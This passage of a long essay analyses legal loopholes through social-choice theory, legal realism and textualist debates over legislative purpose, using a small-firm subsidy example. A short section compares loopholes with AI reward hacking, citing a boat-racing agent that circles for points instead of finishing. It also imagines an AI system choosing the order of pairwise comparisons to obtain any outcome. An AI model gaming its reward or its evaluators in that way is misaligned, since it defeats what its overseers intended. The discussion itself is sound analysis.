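Some critics think a legal system could do that. In *Why Is Law Perverse?*, on the blog Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson says that a weighted average combines criteria consistently. It violates the independence condition, but he says this only shows how misleading the condition is. Levmore suggests that a single decision-maker could avoid inconsistency by assigning points, even if a group can't.

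Katz anticipated this in his 2010 article, in a passage that Overcoming Bias' *More Random Hypocrisy* quotes. He says a utility function hides the influence of irrelevant alternatives because it assumes that somebody has already ranked every possible outcome, whereas people usually decide while still working out the ranking. That may be true, but it makes loopholes a result of an unfinished ranking, which is close to the mismatch account's explanation that drafters can't foresee everything.

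The paper with Sandroni contains a stronger reply, that a law with a finished ranking would be a bad law. Suppose criminals order a man to help rob a bank. The law excuses him for helping if they threaten him with severe pain, but not if they threaten to destroy his manuscript. If he only has to choose between suffering the pain and losing the manuscript, both options are legal because the choice is his own business. A law that maximised u would have to score the pain and the lost manuscript equally, and so treat the robbery alike in both cases. It would either excuse a man who helped rob a bank to save his manuscript or convict one who did it to avoid severe pain.

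I find it hard to imagine anyone defending either law.

But the argument relies on treating every free choice as a tie. A legislature can leave a man to choose between pain and his manuscript without judging them equally bad. So such a law may still have an aim, even though the theorem shows that it doesn't maximise a fixed score.

A second theorem concerns combinations of doctrines. Katz and Sandroni assume that each doctrine is consistent by itself, meaning that it follows some function u wherever it applies, and that when all the applicable doctrines agree, their verdict is the law. With at least three options and two doctrines, every method of combining doctrines can produce a legal system that is open to both kinds of manipulation.

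Their example of a conflict between doctrines is a landowner who fraudulently sells the same land three times. The first buyer forgets to record her purchase in the land register. The second knows about the first sale but records his own purchase. The third knows nothing of the first sale, doesn't check the register, and records last. The first buyer beats the second, who acted in bad faith. The second beats the third, because he recorded earlier. The third beats the first, who never recorded.

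Suppose a court would favour the first buyer if all three buyers were in the case. If only the third is suing her, she loses, so she brings in the second and wins by expansion. If all three are already in court, the third buyer can win by contraction if he pays the second to drop out.

The paper's abstract claims more than this theorem proves. It describes all reasonable legal systems as "necessarily extremely manipulable", meaning open to both methods. The theorem shows that every way of combining doctrines fails for some set of them, but it need not fail for doctrines that happen to agree.

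### Rules against evasion

Legislatures and courts do try to stop such manoeuvres. Some rules target transfers that debtors make just before bankruptcy, and a US currency-reporting statute targets people who split a transaction to stay below the threshold, much as the owner in the subsidy example splits his firm.

A rule against Charles might be that killing stays illegal if he could have escaped earlier. Charles can respond by choosing a place that never had an escape route. If the rule also covers that choice, he has a reason to start preparing even earlier.

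Katz and Sandroni add a first stage, in which a person chooses which issue to face, to see what would happen if the rule reached back indefinitely. They say that nobody can evade a law if no option is illegal in one available issue and legal in another, and they prove that only strict laws meet this standard. Under a strict law, each option is either always legal or always illegal, so the legality of killing could never depend on whether the killer had an alternative.

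The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the definition. If a change in an option's legal status counts as evasion, a law without evasion is one in which the status never changes. Whether the result matters depends on whether the definition covers the right cases.

One of Katz and Sandroni's own examples suggests that their definition of a loophole is too broad. A criminal threatens to reveal a woman's secrets unless she opens her safe. She refuses and destroys the key, and he becomes violent. She couldn't lawfully have killed him over the secrets, so under a law that nobody can evade, she can't kill him now, however badly he is about to hurt her. Katz and Sandroni use the case to show how harsh such a law would be. But their definition also treats her like Charles, since each made killing legal by removing an option.

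A court could distinguish them by asking why they did it. Buell (2011), in *Good Faith and Law Evasion*, argues that examining a person's mental state is the best way to identify an evader, and that doctrines of good faith already do something similar. Under Katz and Sandroni's definition, such a rule would still be open to evasion because it would let the woman defend herself, but that is hardly a defect.

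### Where purpose comes back in

Katz's book doesn't define "loophole". Huang quotes a passage in which Katz says he means what everybody else means, glitches in the law that let lawyers help clients "do things that appear to subvert its purpose". So Katz still uses purpose, or the appearance of it, to select the cases his theory explains. Katz could reply that the appearance is an illusion and that his theory explains the illusion, but he would then need to show that no real purpose lies behind his examples.

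Contrived self-defence doesn't show this. Suppose the law's purpose is that people should not kill if they could have stayed safe without killing. This one purpose produces all four verdicts in the table. By that standard, Charles also should not have killed, because he could have stayed safe by keeping away from the dead end. The legal test covers only his options when the attack begins, while the purpose also covers his earlier options, so the mismatch account fits the case well.

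Katz and Sandroni give some reason to doubt that this is the whole purpose. They warn that a duty to avoid situations in which one may have to kill could grow into a duty to stay out of dangerous neighbourhoods. Most people would resist that, because they also care about the freedom to go where they like. There are then two aims again, and somebody has to decide how much each one counts.

The informal theory replaces one purpose with several criteria, which a sceptic can question in the same way. If we doubt that a statute has a purpose before a judge states one, we should equally doubt that it contains a principle against disproportionate punishment and a principle of rights, with weights that settle conflicts between them. Katz's tax example has the same difficulty. He says that the law taxes whoever earned the income, and that several criteria bear on who earned income from an investment,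 such as who decides how the asset is used and at what price it might be sold. When these criteria conflict, they don't determine on their own who should pay the tax.

The formal model avoids this difficulty because it starts from verdicts and needs no criteria. However, it needs a list of options, and someone has to decide when two options are the same. Charles manipulates the law only if killing in a dead end is the same option as killing beside an open door. If they are different options, the law can permit one and forbid the other without inconsistency. If we describe every option so fully that the description includes the alternatives, any legal system fits some function u, such as one that scores each legal option 1 and each illegal option 0.

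A modeller therefore has to decide which differences matter, and the obvious way to do so is to consider the statute's purpose. In Katz's asylum example, the tourist who criticises his government removes the option of going home and living in peace. Whether staying in the United States is then a relevantly different option depends on the purpose of asylum. The mismatch account also depended on that purpose.

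Katz and Sandroni say their theory complements the standard account, a more modest claim than Katz made in 2010. But they remain doubtful about purpose, arguing that because a reasonable legal system doesn't rank all the options, its goal is harder to identify and a rule against evasion is harder to justify by appealing to that goal.

### Blame and ordinary planning

Katz concludes that a lawyer who exploits a loophole deserves no more criticism than a parliamentarian who defeats a bill with a killer amendment. A majority preferred the original bill to the status quo, but another majority preferred the amended bill to the original, and a third preferred the status quo to the amended bill. Nothing therefore makes the original bill the legislature's "true" wish.

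This is a good argument about the law faculty, where every option loses to some other. It also works for the three buyers, each of whom has a better claim than one rival and a worse claim than the other. Katz and Sandroni say it is hard to see what principle should stop the first buyer from bringing in the second, and that the same holds for every other type of manipulation, but it doesn't hold for Charles. Escape is legal in every row of the table that includes it, and it makes killing illegal whenever both are available. Charles removes the one option that the law clearly prefers to killing, so he can't claim that all the alternatives were equally arbitrary.

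Huang objects more generally that even if loopholes are unavoidable, a lawyer still chooses to use a particular one for a particular client and is responsible for that choice. He says people who complain about loopholes are usually troubled by what someone gained from one and how, and the logical necessity of loopholes doesn't address that. Katz's comparison with a chess player who sacrifices a piece doesn't answer Huang, because chess players agree to a game that allows sacrifices, while the lawyer's manoeuvre may harm people who never agreed to it, such as creditors or a dead man.

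The theory also has difficulty separating exploitation from ordinary planning. One of Katz and Sandroni's standard cases is a manufacturer who replaces careless workers with the best machine available. The machine causes accidents at the same rate, but the manufacturer is no longer liable, because nobody was negligent and the machine isn't defective. Many people would call that a sensible purchase. Katz and Sandroni accept that the boundary is fluid and intend their examples to show this.

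In a review of *Why the Law Is So Perverse*, Miller (2012) rejects Katz's claim that exploiting loopholes is a lawyer's "daily bread", and points to lawyers who plan estates, settle divorces and help accident victims. Such work often changes a client's options and legal position, so a theory based only on those changes can't identify which work to condemn. Buell separates evasion from successful deterrence by asking whether the new conduct offends the law's "normative stance" as much as the old conduct did. This distinction is usable, but it relies on something very like purpose.

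### Exploitation without a true reward

If Katz is right, people can exploit a system of rules even when there is no true reward for them to lower. An observer could establish that the rules are exploitable from the verdicts alone, by finding an option whose legal status changes when other options are added or removed. Hackability, by contrast, requires two reward functions, and someone has to specify which is the true one.

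However, the two ideas apply to different cases. A reward function gives every course of action a number, so by Katz and Sandroni's first theorem nobody can manipulate it by contraction or expansion. The points in CoastRunners rank every way of driving the boat, and closing off one route doesn't change the order of the rest. Circling in the lagoon therefore doesn't count as manipulation under their model. To say that the agent exploited the points, we have to compare them with something else, such as finishing the race.

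The small-firm subsidy is similar. It forbids none of the owner's three options, so in the model it is a strict law that nobody can evade. We would have to say that three companies under one owner are really the same firm as before to treat the paper split, B, as a manipulation. The state would then be refusing to pay that firm under one description and paying it under another. Whether the three companies are the same firm depends, again, on what the subsidy is for.

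Katz's theory is more useful where the standard is a set of comparisons that no reward function fits. Suppose a designer asks the law faculty to judge an AI system's proposals two at a time, by majority vote. The professors would prefer a €100 fine to no fine, €1,000 to €100, and no fine to €1,000. No true reward could produce this cycle, so there would be none for a proxy to depart from. But a system that chose the order of the comparisons could still obtain any of the three outcomes.

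## The legal-realist argument that judges choose the purpose

Katz and Sandroni doubt that a reasonable legal system has a single goal. Decades earlier, legal realists had raised a more basic doubt about whether the legislature sets the goal at all. In 1930 the law professor Max Radin argued that judges can choose how broadly to describe what a statute is for. If judges can choose freely, the owner who splits his 120-worker firm on paper defeats no purpose at the time, because no judge has yet decided what the subsidy was meant to achieve.

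### Radin's argument

*Ruminations on Statutory Interpretation in the Burger Court* (Cox, 1985) describes the doctrine that realists attacked, in which a court was the legislature's passive agent and applied the plain meaning of the enacted words. Realists replied that the meaning of words is indeterminate and that legislative intent is a fiction. The most extreme of them thought that judges create the law of a statute and that legislatures only give them the occasion to do so. Cox warns that this picture of the passive judge may be partly a caricature, since the fullest descriptions of it come from the doctrine's critics.

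MacCallum, in *Legislative Intent* (1966), and Smith between them report Radin's argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A legislature has many members, who may have conflicting intentions about a statute or none at all, so a genuine shared intention is rare.
2. Even if the members share one, nobody can discover it from the records of their proceedings.
3. Purpose doesn't offer a way out, because almost every end is itself a means to a further end.
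4. A judge therefore chooses the level at which to state the purpose.
5. When different levels favour different parties, her choice decides the case.

According to Jones in *The Plain Meaning Rule and Extrinsic Aids* (1939), Radin concluded that judges should apply statutes based on their own convictions about the worth of the conflicting interests. Cox points out that scepticism alone doesn't support this conclusion. If no rule binds judges, they could use their power freely or decline to use it, and the sceptical argument gives no reason to prefer either.

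Textualists later emphasized the difficulty of finding one intention among many legislators. The chain of ends is a separate problem, because it would arise even if a legislature had only one member.

### Climbing the chain

Suppose one person enacted the small-firm subsidy. He wanted the state to pay small firms in order to protect competition, and he wanted competition because it promotes welfare. A judge ruling on the paper split (B) can state the purpose at any of these three levels.

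| Purpose as stated | B compared with keeping the firm whole (A) | Is B a loophole? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pay small firms | Better: three companies of 40 workers receive payments | No |
| Protect competition | Worse: the three companies don't compete with one another, and their owner gains on rivals that really are small | Yes |
| Promote welfare | Unclear: it depends on what the owner does with the money and what else the state could have bought | Open |

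The legislator had all three aims from the start. A judge who picks the lowest-level aim orders the state to pay, while one who picks competition may refuse, and each relies on an aim the legislator actually had.

Some of the uncertainty in the table is factual. If the firm's main rival employs 5,000 people, 120 units for a mid-sized competitor might be good for competition. Evidence about the market could settle that without the judge choosing a purpose. But even the lowest level involves the kind of choice Radin had in mind. "Small firm" may mean a company with few workers, as the provision counts them, or a business that is small when all its companies are added together. On the second reading, B is already a loophole at that level.

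A statute's aims can't always be ranked from specific to general. Smith imagines a legislature that decriminalises certain drugs and has the state distribute them, so that children stop leaving school to deal. The legislature could instead have enforced school attendance to disrupt the drug trade. Keeping children in school is neither more nor less general an aim than disrupting the drug trade, so a judge couldn't use a rule such as "choose the most specific purpose" to pick between them.

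The chain proves that a statute can have several purposes, not that it has none, since the legislator wanted all three things before any dispute arose. He wanted the payments because he expected them to protect competition, and the paper split obtains the payments without protecting it. One could define a loophole as conduct that secures a means but not the end for which somebody wanted it. This definition requires two neighbouring levels of the chain and doesn't make either of them the true purpose.

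A realist can answer that the same reasoning would class too many acts as loopholes. Suppose the owner honestly sells two plants (C), and the new owners compete hard but run the plants so badly that everyone is worse off. The sale has increased competition without improving welfare, so it too has achieved the means without the end, yet hardly anyone would call it a loophole. Someone therefore has to decide how far up the chain of means and ends to look.

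### Ruling out the ends of the chain

Smith accepts that no principle picks out a single level. His example is a tax statute whose makers want to promote the common good, to secure a fair rate of corporate tax, to make a rebate available to a certain type of company, and to have one particular company claim it. He argues that several of these can be ruled out on grounds that people with very different views of interpretation should accept:

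- An aim that singles out one company doesn't count, because the law should govern by general rules.
- The common good doesn't count, because it is too abstract to help with any dispute that is likely to arise.
- An aim that only repeats the enacted words adds nothing to them.

He also leaves out ulterior aims such as winning the next election. A court that filled gaps in a statute by asking what would help the government win would be serving the government's electoral interests.

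For the subsidy, these limits rule out "promote welfare" as too abstract and "pay small firms" as a repetition of the text. Two purposes remain: protecting competition and, slightly below it on the chain, helping small firms with their fixed costs. B does worse than A under both, so Radin's judge can still choose between them, but the choice no longer affects the result.

Smith removes "pay small firms" because the judge has already taken that aim into account in reading the text. That is a good reason not to count the aim twice, but it is not evidence that the legislature wanted anything more. If the subsidy was a bare bargain (P3), the statute has no purpose beyond the aim already in its text, and it would be wrong to treat competition as its purpose instead. Smith allows that some statutes may have no purpose in his sense.

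### Landis and the legislative record

James Landis answered Radin in the same year. He distinguished two senses of "intent": the meaning legislators intended their words to have, and the purpose they hoped to achieve. According to MacCallum's summary, Landis held that legislatures usually have an intended meaning, and apparently a purpose too. MacCallum also reports him as holding that the records clearly reveal the intent where it exists.

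The records are extensive. *Leviathan and Interpretive Revolution* (2013) lists the successive revisions of a bill, what members said about it in committee and on the floor, and what experts and other witnesses told them. In the 1980s the US Supreme Court used such material in more than half of its opinions on federal statutes. Some of it shows what problem the members were considering. *Value of Legislative History of Federal Statutes* (1925) gives the example of the Harter Act, a shipping statute. The Supreme Court explained why Congress had passed it by using a petition from the Glasgow Corn Trade Association that a committee had reprinted in its report. Congress may not have fully shared the petitioners' grievance, but the petition was in print before anyone sued under the Act.

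Jones describes a case in which the record was more direct. The Mann Act made it a federal crime to help transport a woman across a state line for prostitution, debauchery "or for any other immoral purpose". In *Caminetti v. United States* (1917), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the Act covered a man who had crossed a state line with a willing companion and no money involved. House members had raised this question during the debates, and Representative Mann, who wrote the bill and chaired the committee responsible for it, had assured them that it targeted only "vice as a business". The majority refused to consider his answer because it found the Act's words plain, and it held that the Act applied.

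*Caminetti* is the reverse of a loophole case, since the text reached further than its sponsor wanted, but it is still strong evidence for Landis. Mann's answer was on the record before the defendant set out on his journey, so no judge could have invented it for the case. It also avoids the chain of ends, because a judge who relied on it wouldn't have to decide whether Congress opposed commercial vice for the sake of the women or of public morals. Radin could object that Mann was only one member, but the others had heard his answer before they voted.

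Something similar could happen with the subsidy. Suppose a member had asked in debate whether an owner could qualify by splitting his firm into several companies, and the sponsor had said no. That answer would rank B below A before anybody tried B, without stating the subsidy's purpose.

Such exchanges are probably rare about loopholes, because a legislature that foresees a manoeuvre will often amend the bill to prevent it. Jones, who generally favours the use of legislative records, accepts that when an issue was unforeseen the judge has to give the statute a meaning "which it did not possess before". He thinks the judge should then follow Landis's second sense of intent and advance the legislators' objectives. But a legislator may name small firms, competition and general prosperity as objectives in a single speech, and the judge must again choose which to advance.

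MacCallum criticises some of Landis's supporters for a different mistake. They defined legislative intent as the "objective footprints" that the process of enactment leaves behind. That record can be evidence of an intent, but it can't create one if the legislature has none.

MacCallum's own use of the two senses of intent is more helpful for loopholes. He points out that people may not understand a legislator's words as he expected, or they may understand them perfectly and act on them with results that disappoint him. The paper split is an example of the second, because the provision counts each company as a separate employer and the owner acted on that rule. A judge who reads the provision so that it achieves its purpose anyway is refusing to consider that the legislator misjudged. MacCallum says she would be departing from what the legislator meant by his words, but he doesn't say she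 would be wrong to do so. It follows that B could defeat the legislator's purpose and the owner could still be entitled to the money.

### Reasonable legislators

Radin's allies also continued to appeal to purpose. *Legal Functionalism* quotes a 1931 creed by Karl Llewellyn, a leading realist, that treats law as "a means to social ends" and calls for constantly examining each part for its purpose. MacCallum observes that writers who sided with Radin stopped speaking of legislative intent but still spoke freely of the purposes, policies and objectives of statutes. None of the leading discussions, including a later one by Radin, explained why his arguments against intent didn't also apply to these.

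Courts can apply Hart and Sacks's presumption that legislators are reasonable people with reasonable purposes without knowing what any legislator actually thought. A court gives up the presumption only if the contrary is unmistakable. Otherwise it compares the law before and after the statute and asks why reasonable legislators would have made the change. Fallon (2019), in *The Statutory Interpretation Muddle*, quotes a further instruction to decide what purpose "ought to be attributed to the statute". By using the word "attributed", Hart and Sacks concede a good deal to Radin. Cox describes the approach as a compromise that treats the author and the interpreter of a statute as rough equals. Judges may choose the purpose, but the text and principles about the proper work of courts limit their choices.

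Helping with fixed costs is an obvious reason for the subsidy. It is harder to think of a reason to pay a business of 120 people for registering two more companies, so the presumption counts against B. The presumption also makes the bare bargain a less likely reading of the subsidy, but can't exclude that reading, because reasonable people compromise.

Smith has three objections to defining purpose by what a reasonable legislator would have intended. One is that reasonable people disagree, so the purpose depends on which legislator the judge imagines. One reasonable legislator might want small firms to survive, while another might want more people to own a firm. Even a single reasonable legislator can have aims that conflict in circumstances she didn't foresee.

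Smith also asks why an imaginary legislator should have any authority. If a statute binds people because the actual legislature enacted it, then what somebody else would have wanted is at most evidence of what the legislature wanted. The question of authority matters most when a court refuses to pay the owner. An economist who says that B defeats the only sensible reason for such a subsidy claims no authority over him, but she still has to explain why the sensible policy she is comparing B with is this statute's purpose.

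Finally, there are some statutes that no reasonable legislator would have enacted. Smith finds it implausible that these have no purpose, rather than a bad one. Suppose a legislature forbids members of a religious minority to own shops, and a shopkeeper transfers hers on paper to a friend of another faith but keeps running it. She has plainly found a loophole, and an admirable one. Everyone can see what aim she has defeated, though no reasonable person would have pursued it. A loophole judgement therefore seems to require an aim that somebody had, whether or not it was a good one.

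When the text, the surrounding law and common sense all point to one aim, the presumption yields a standard that existed when the statute was enacted, and an owner could have worked it out then. But when reasonable legislators would have disagreed about the aim, the judge chooses one after the fact.

### The statute's role among other laws

Goldsworthy rejects the functional account, which identifies a statute's purpose with its role in the legal system, because he thinks a law can only have the purpose its makers gave it. Smith replies that philosophers disagree about this even for ordinary artefacts. Some hold that a tool's function depends on what it does in the world, and a statute operates alongside many other laws that its makers may not have had in mind.

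This account appeals to anyone worried about judges who invent purposes, because the other laws are already in force when the owner acts. If another statute refunds small firms their fixed costs, he can find that out before he splits his firm. If the legislature repeals the refund, the role can change, and B then becomes a loophole even though the subsidy and the manoeuvre are the same. But on any given date, there would still be an answer to whether B is a loophole.

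Smith objects that the account merges a statute's purpose with its legal effect, meaning what the statute contributes to the content of the law. The subsidy gives every company with fewer than 50 workers a right to one unit per worker. If that legal effect is also the statute's role, and its role is its purpose, then B fulfils the purpose exactly. The same would hold for any statute, so there would be no loopholes under the mismatch account, which requires that a statute's text and purpose can differ.

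A defender could describe the statute's role by its effects on society, such as keeping small firms in business when no other law does. That restores the difference between text and purpose, but it also restores the chain of purposes, since keeping small firms in business contributes to competition, which contributes to welfare. Other statutes narrow the possibilities, but they don't determine which level of the chain is the statute's purpose.

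### Dworkin's constructed purpose

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin accepted that interpreters construct purposes but denied that this leaves them free to choose any purpose they like. In *Law's Empire* (1986), he describes interpretation as imposing a purpose on a text or practice to make it the best possible example of its kind. The purpose must fit enough of the text and its history to count as an interpretation rather than an invention. Among the purposes that fit, the interpreter prefers the one that best justifies the text or practice in terms of political morality.

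Fit rules out the claim that the subsidy's purpose is to help large employers, because it pays them nothing. Fixed costs and competition both fit fairly well, and so does wider ownership, though the provision doesn't mention who owns a company. The bare bargain fits perfectly but does little to justify the subsidy, since "some members wanted more and others less" gives a taxpayer no reason to pay. An interpreter who follows Dworkin will probably reject it and conclude that B is a loophole.

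Another interpreter could use the same two tests and decide for the owner. She might think fairness requires the state to keep to the terms on which opposing parties agreed, which would give the bargain a respectable justification. Dworkin would say that one of the two interpreters is mistaken, because one interpretation is better than the other even if they never settle which. In his view, then, an answer exists before any judge rules. A realist who doubts that political morality contains such answers will accept only that the judge has fewer options than Radin supposed.

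Timing is a problem on either view. Dworkin's ideal judge reads a statute in light of what has happened since it was enacted, including later laws and decisions. The best interpretation in the year of the trial may therefore differ from the best one in the year of the split, and only the earlier one could have guided the owner.

The law against minority shopkeepers is also a difficulty because it has no decent justification, so looking for the best one tends to hide the purpose that the shopkeeper actually defeated. The purpose that gives judges a good reason to enforce a law can differ from the purpose that is frustrated when someone evades it.

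### Fallon on normative choice

Fallon doubts that interpreters can ever avoid choosing a purpose in contested cases, and he credits Dworkin with a powerful argument against reading statutes as if they were conversation. He begins with an ordinary conversation in which two parents agree to ground their daughter for two weeks. She asks one of them whether that rules out church and music lessons. The parent who is present can answer for both, because both assumed such things were allowed, and that shared assumption is part of what they meant.

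Fallon argues that a legislature usually has no such shared assumptions about the points that reach the courts. Its members share only minimal intentions, such as to make law, in English, with whatever consequences the words necessarily carry. These intentions don't settle a case like *Smith v. United States* (1993). A man had traded a gun for drugs, and a statute increased the sentence of anyone who "uses" a firearm in connection with drug trafficking. The majority held that trading a gun is using it. Justice Scalia thought people would normally take using a firearm to mean using it as a weapon. He may have been right about normal usage, but a legislator could still have meant the wider sense.

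Fallon says that textualists invent a statute's objective intent and purposivists invent the purpose they attribute to it. He says that people who invent what determines a statute's meaning can't then claim to have discovered that meaning. The real disagreement between textualists and purposivists is about which values should guide the invention. Purposivists tend to appeal to justice and good government, while textualists tend to appeal to democracy.

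Unlike Radin, he limits his claim to cases that people can reasonably contest. It doesn't cover a statute that forbids driving an unregistered vehicle, for example, because nobody hesitates over what that means. Even in contested cases, he wants judges to give weight to how ordinary people understand the words, and to give it more weight the more widely it is shared. He argues that a legal system loses legitimacy if people can't work out their rights by reading the law in the ordinary way. This approach helps the owner of the three companies, because an ordinary reader of the subsidy would conclude that each company qualifies.

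Fallon argues persuasively that a judge who chooses among several defensible purposes must rely on values. He says only that an attributed purpose is typically a fiction, and the stronger claim that it always is would be less persuasive. Mann's answer to the House, for example, was not a fiction. Members who never thought about the equivalent of church and music lessons may also agree on what they want a statute to achieve.

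### Before anyone has ruled

Suppose the owner splits his firm in March and a judge announces the next year that the subsidy was meant to protect competition. A clear record like the Mann one would have made B a loophole in March. The other replies to Radin often only limit what the judge may later announce, and it isn't obvious that limits are enough.

Whether an action is a loophole is sometimes settled before the judge chooses the statute's purpose. If the action ranks below an alternative under every admissible purpose, it was already a loophole before she ruled. Similarly, a student who hands in a blank exam has already failed even if the examiner has yet to choose among three marking schemes, because a blank paper fails under all of them. In such cases the judge's choice affects her reasons but not the verdict, so a realist can accept that she constructs the purpose and still accept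 the verdict.

If B defeats some admissible purposes but not others, no fact in March made B a loophole. The judge may still have good grounds to refuse the payment, and her ruling will apply to the next owner who tries the same thing. But she can't truthfully say this owner defeated a purpose the subsidy already had.

In March, his lawyer could have predicted, perhaps correctly, that a court would probably call the split a loophole. A realist may think the law offers nothing beyond such predictions. But the judge can't decide the case by predicting her own decision, so she needs another standard.

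The verdict on the paper split still depends mainly on the bare bargain, so it matters more whether the judge may assume that the legislature agreed on anything beyond the payments than where she stops on Radin's chain. Hart and Sacks presume that the legislature did, and Dworkin's test of justification tends to support the same assumption, but neither can rule out that it agreed only on the number 50.

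## The textualist argument that a legislature has only its text

Many textualists think the bare bargain is close to the norm, while anyone who thinks statutes have purposes will treat it as an awkward exception. On the textualist view, legislators agree on words but have no collective purpose behind them. The owner who splits his 120-worker firm on paper (B) would then be taking money the statute offers, without defeating any purpose.

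This position combines three claims. The first is that a legislature is the kind of crowd that has no purpose. The second is that, whatever the members wanted, they compromised on how far to pursue it, and the text records that compromise. The third is that only the words bind anybody, because the words are what the legislature enacted. The second and third claims could both be true even if the legislature's purpose were perfectly clear.

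### Three legislators, three purposes

The claim that legislative intent does not exist draws on social choice theory, which studies how groups turn individual preferences into joint decisions. Frank Easterbrook, then a law professor and later a federal appeals judge, used the theory in *Statutes' Domains* (1983) to argue that a legislature has no hidden design for judges to discover. *What Is Textualism?* (Nelson 2005) cites that article as an attack on the idea that a body with many members can have an intent. The political scientist Kenneth Shepsle stated the same conclusion in the title of his 1992 article, *Congress Is a "They," Not an "It"*.

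Suppose a legislature has three members, Ada, Ben and Cora, who all vote for the small-firm subsidy but rank its possible purposes differently.

| Legislator | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ada | P1: help with fixed costs | P2: spread ownership | P3: bare bargain |
| Ben | P2: spread ownership | P3: bare bargain | P1: help with fixed costs |
| Cora | P3: bare bargain | P1: help with fixed costs | P2: spread ownership |

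Two of the three prefer P1 to P2, two prefer P2 to P3, and two prefer P3 to P1. This is a majority cycle, like the law faculty's cycle over late marking, so the group has no favourite. A preamble wouldn't solve this, because the purpose it stated would depend on the order of the votes.

The legislature has no collective purpose for the paper split (B) to defeat, only individual purposes such as Ada's. It can still rank the owner's three options consistently, because a cycle over purposes need not produce a cycle over options. Suppose each legislator judges the options by their favourite purpose, and Ben counts public money as a small cost. Ada and Ben then both put the genuine sale (C) first, keeping the firm whole (A) second and B last. Cora ranks B and C equal, with A below them. By majority vote C beats A, C beats B, and A beats B. The legislature therefore ranks the paper split last,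 and this ranking is all that is needed to judge whether it is a loophole.

The result is fragile. If Ben doesn't mind wasting public money, he is indifferent between A and B, and the vote on that pair is a draw. Some other preferences would make the three options cycle. The vote is also hypothetical. But the example shows how much the social-choice argument leaves open. Arrow's theorem rules out a voting method that works for every set of rankings, but majority voting could still work for most of them. If Cora had agreed with Ada, P1 would have been the majority's purpose.

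Another problem with using voting cycles to argue against purpose is that the order of votes can also determine a statute's wording, including the number 50. If that makes the purpose unreal, it should make the text unreal too. Textualists accept the text because the legislature voted on it under its own rules. That is a sensible reason to give the text authority, but it doesn't show that the purpose is unreal.

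In *Reading Law* (2012), Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court justice most closely associated with textualism, and Bryan Garner make a simpler version of the existence claim, close to Radin's. Goldsworthy's *Legislative Intentions in Antonin Scalia's and Bryan Garner's Textualism* (2021) quotes their view that collective intent is "pure fiction" and that a majority has agreed only on the final wording.

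Manning (2015), in *Inside Congress's Mind*, finds scepticism about legislative intent in Radin, later pragmatists and Dworkin as well as among textualists. Lincoln's Inn's *In Defence of Legislative Intention* (2020) adds the High Court of Australia, which has called legislative intention a useless fiction, and the English judge Sir John Laws, who wanted to give up intention and look for a purpose in the statute itself. As Laws's proposal shows, the claim that legislative intent does not exist threatens purpose understood as what the actual legislature meant, but someone who locates purpose in a reasonable legislator, or in the statute's role among other laws, can accept it.

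Smith points out that a general doubt about group intentions would also apply to companies, clubs and appeal courts. The Australian High Court expressed doubts about legislative intentions in a case where it readily attributed intentions to a church, and its only explanation was that the context was different.

### Intentions formed by procedure

*The Reality and Indispensability of Legislative Intentions* (Ekins and Goldsworthy, 2014) defends legislative intent against these doubts. It builds on a theory Ekins had developed in a book, which mainly holds that one cannot find a group's intention by tallying the intentions of its members.

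The New Rambler Review's *The Best of All Possible Congresses* explains the idea with the example of two people making sausages. One grinds the meat, the other stuffs the casings, and neither gets in the other's way. They make the sausages jointly, although neither does the whole job. On this theory, legislators share the goal of changing the law when there is reason to, and they agree to pursue it through committees and majority votes. When a bill passes, the change it proposes becomes the group's act, even for members who voted against it. Law & Liberty's *Who's Afraid of Legislative Intent?* stresses that the members see themselves as changing the law and using the text to communicate the change.

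By this reasoning, Ada, Ben and Cora formed an intention when they passed the subsidy, whether or not there was a cycle. It is less clear what they intended, beyond paying one unit per worker to each company with fewer than 50. If the sponsor had presented the bill as a plan for covering small firms' fixed costs, one could argue that they adopted the plan along with the rule. Without such evidence, the shared procedure establishes that the legislature intended to enact this rule but leaves open why. According to Smith, Ekins himself worries that judges who appeal to purpose overlook the means the legislature chose. So even if his theory of legislative intent is right, the owner could still be entitled to keep the money.

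The theory may not fit real legislatures, either. *The Normative Construction of Legislative Intent* argues that philosophers designed their accounts of shared intention for small groups, and that there is little reason to think a legislature meets the conditions. Unlike the two sausage makers, who both know what they are making, a legislator may vote on a clause she has never read.

In response, *Defending Aggregated Legislative Intent* holds that a provision's intended meaning is whatever a large enough share of the members meant by it. Cycles are less of a threat to this view than they first appear, because two of three members can understand a clause the same way even if they rank its purposes differently.

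In *Who Cares How Congress Really Works?*, Doerfler (2017) agrees with the sceptics' conclusion but not their reasoning. He argues that adding up members' attitudes is neither necessary nor sufficient for a shared intention. A company can intend to settle a lawsuit that most of its members have never heard of, because they have agreed to leave legal strategy to its chief lawyer. Members of Congress have not agreed to treat a sponsor's view of a bill as their own, and they have no way of reconciling what a committee meant when it drafted the bill with what later members meant when they amended it. Doerfler concludes that Congress has few, if any, intentions beyond enacting the text.

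This argument is better than the one from cycles because it doesn't require members' rankings to happen to produce a cycle. Whether it applies still depends on how a particular legislature works. If members agreed in advance to treat the sponsor's explanation as their own, they would have the structure that Doerfler finds missing in Congress.

### A change in the world

Smith leaves open whether legislatures can have intentions and asks which intentions would count as a purpose if they can. Much like Landis, he separates what legislators mean to communicate from what they mean to bring about. He proposes that a statute's purpose is a state of affairs in the world that the legislature meant to produce through law. An intention to add a certain rule to the law is not enough, because a legislature that wants a rule will normally state it, so a reader would learn nothing new from a purpose of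 that kind.

His best illustration is an American statute about which lawsuits federal courts may hear. Some suits qualify because the parties are citizens of different states, or because one of them is a foreigner. Congress wanted fewer such cases, so it provided that a foreigner with permanent residence counts as a citizen of the state where he lives. That kept his suits against citizens of that state out of federal court. But if he sued a foreigner who wasn't a permanent resident of that state, the suit now counted as one between a state citizen and a foreigner, so federal courts could hear a dispute between two foreigners that they couldn't hear before. Congress had said exactly what it meant to say, but in this situation the rule worked against its aim of reducing such cases.

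The paper split has the same structure if the legislature wanted the subsidy to change something beyond who receives money. Ada, Ben and Cora disagree about that. Smith answers such disagreement by arguing that legislators can want the same state of affairs for different reasons, and that those who disagree about specifics may still share a more general aim that is definite enough to be useful. Ada and Ben both want more small firms that stand on their own. B produces none and costs the state 120 units, so it serves that aim worse than A does. Cora doesn't share the aim, and Smith deliberately leaves open how many legislators have to.

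He also doubts that legislators disagree as often as sceptics suppose, since no legislature could pass so many statutes if its members fought over every one. That seems right for routine legislation. But he allows that the United States may be an exception, and most of the textualist argument is about Congress.

### Where the bargain stops

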